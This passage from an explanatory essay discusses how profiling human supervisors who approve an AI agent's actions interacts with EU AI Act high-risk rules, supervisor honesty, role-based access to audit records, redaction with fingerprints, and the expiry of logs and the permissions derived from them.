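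Using profiles to judge staff could also bring the system under the AI Act's high-risk rules, which cover AI used to monitor or evaluate workers or to allocate tasks based on individual behaviour (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 57*). Some systems used for these purposes are exempt if they pose little risk, but under draft Commission guidelines the exemption isn't available to a system that profiles people, for example by assessing their reliability at work (Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission guidelines on high risk AI implications for the workplace*). A profile used only to decide when an agent asks for approval may fall outside the high-risk category, but one used to rank supervisors or route requests by their past behaviour probably falls inside it. Even giving difficult requests to people who have passed planted tests could count if an AI system allocates the requests, so an employer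 should get legal advice first. Employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work (European Commission's text of Article 26).

Scoring may also make supervisors less honest. The developers who admitted to researchers that they had approved requests without much thought might not have told their managers. A supervisor who expects to lose a bonus over a careless Friday has reason to keep quiet about it, which leaves the five approvals in the profile. American aviation deals with a similar problem by letting pilots report their mistakes to NASA. The aviation regulator doesn't use those reports to punish them, except in cases of accidents or crimes.

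### Enough records without constant surveillance

Auditors need detailed records over long periods, while supervisors benefit from short, vague ones. Much of this conflict goes away if different people see different parts of the record.

| Person | What they see |
|---|---|
| Supervisor | Their own profile, past answers and results on retired tests |
| Systems team | Every profile and its test results, under codes instead of names |
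| Compliance officer | The name behind a code, if a profile breaches the floor or someone suffers harm |
| Line manager | Results for the whole team, and a name only if the compliance officer releases it for a stated reason |
| Customer affected by an action | What the agent did, who is responsible and how to reverse it |

Replacing names with codes offers little protection in a small team where everyone knows who works nights. The organisation should therefore also promise in writing that it won't use profiles to set pay or punish honest mistakes. It can make an exception for deliberate misconduct, such as approving a colleague's fraud. If planted tests show that someone can't do the job safely, the organisation can still move them to other work, but it should base that decision on the tests, not the profile.

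The logs will contain other people's data too, such as customer records in requests. *Traccia* (2026), a system for recording what AI does, removes sensitive information before a log leaves the company's system and stores digital fingerprints of the original inputs and outputs. An auditor can use a fingerprint to check that an original is unchanged, but can't reconstruct the original from it. For high-risk actions, the organisation could keep the original in a locked store for a limited time, so that the auditor can see exactly what the supervisor saw.

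Deleting old logs protects supervisors, but it can leave a profile that nobody can explain. If the system deletes Eli's ten approvals after six months but keeps the permission they created, neither Eli nor the auditor can challenge that permission. The system's estimate of what Eli would approve should expire along with the answers it was based on. The agent would then ask Eli about the test folder again, which takes a few seconds and gives the auditor a new answer to check.
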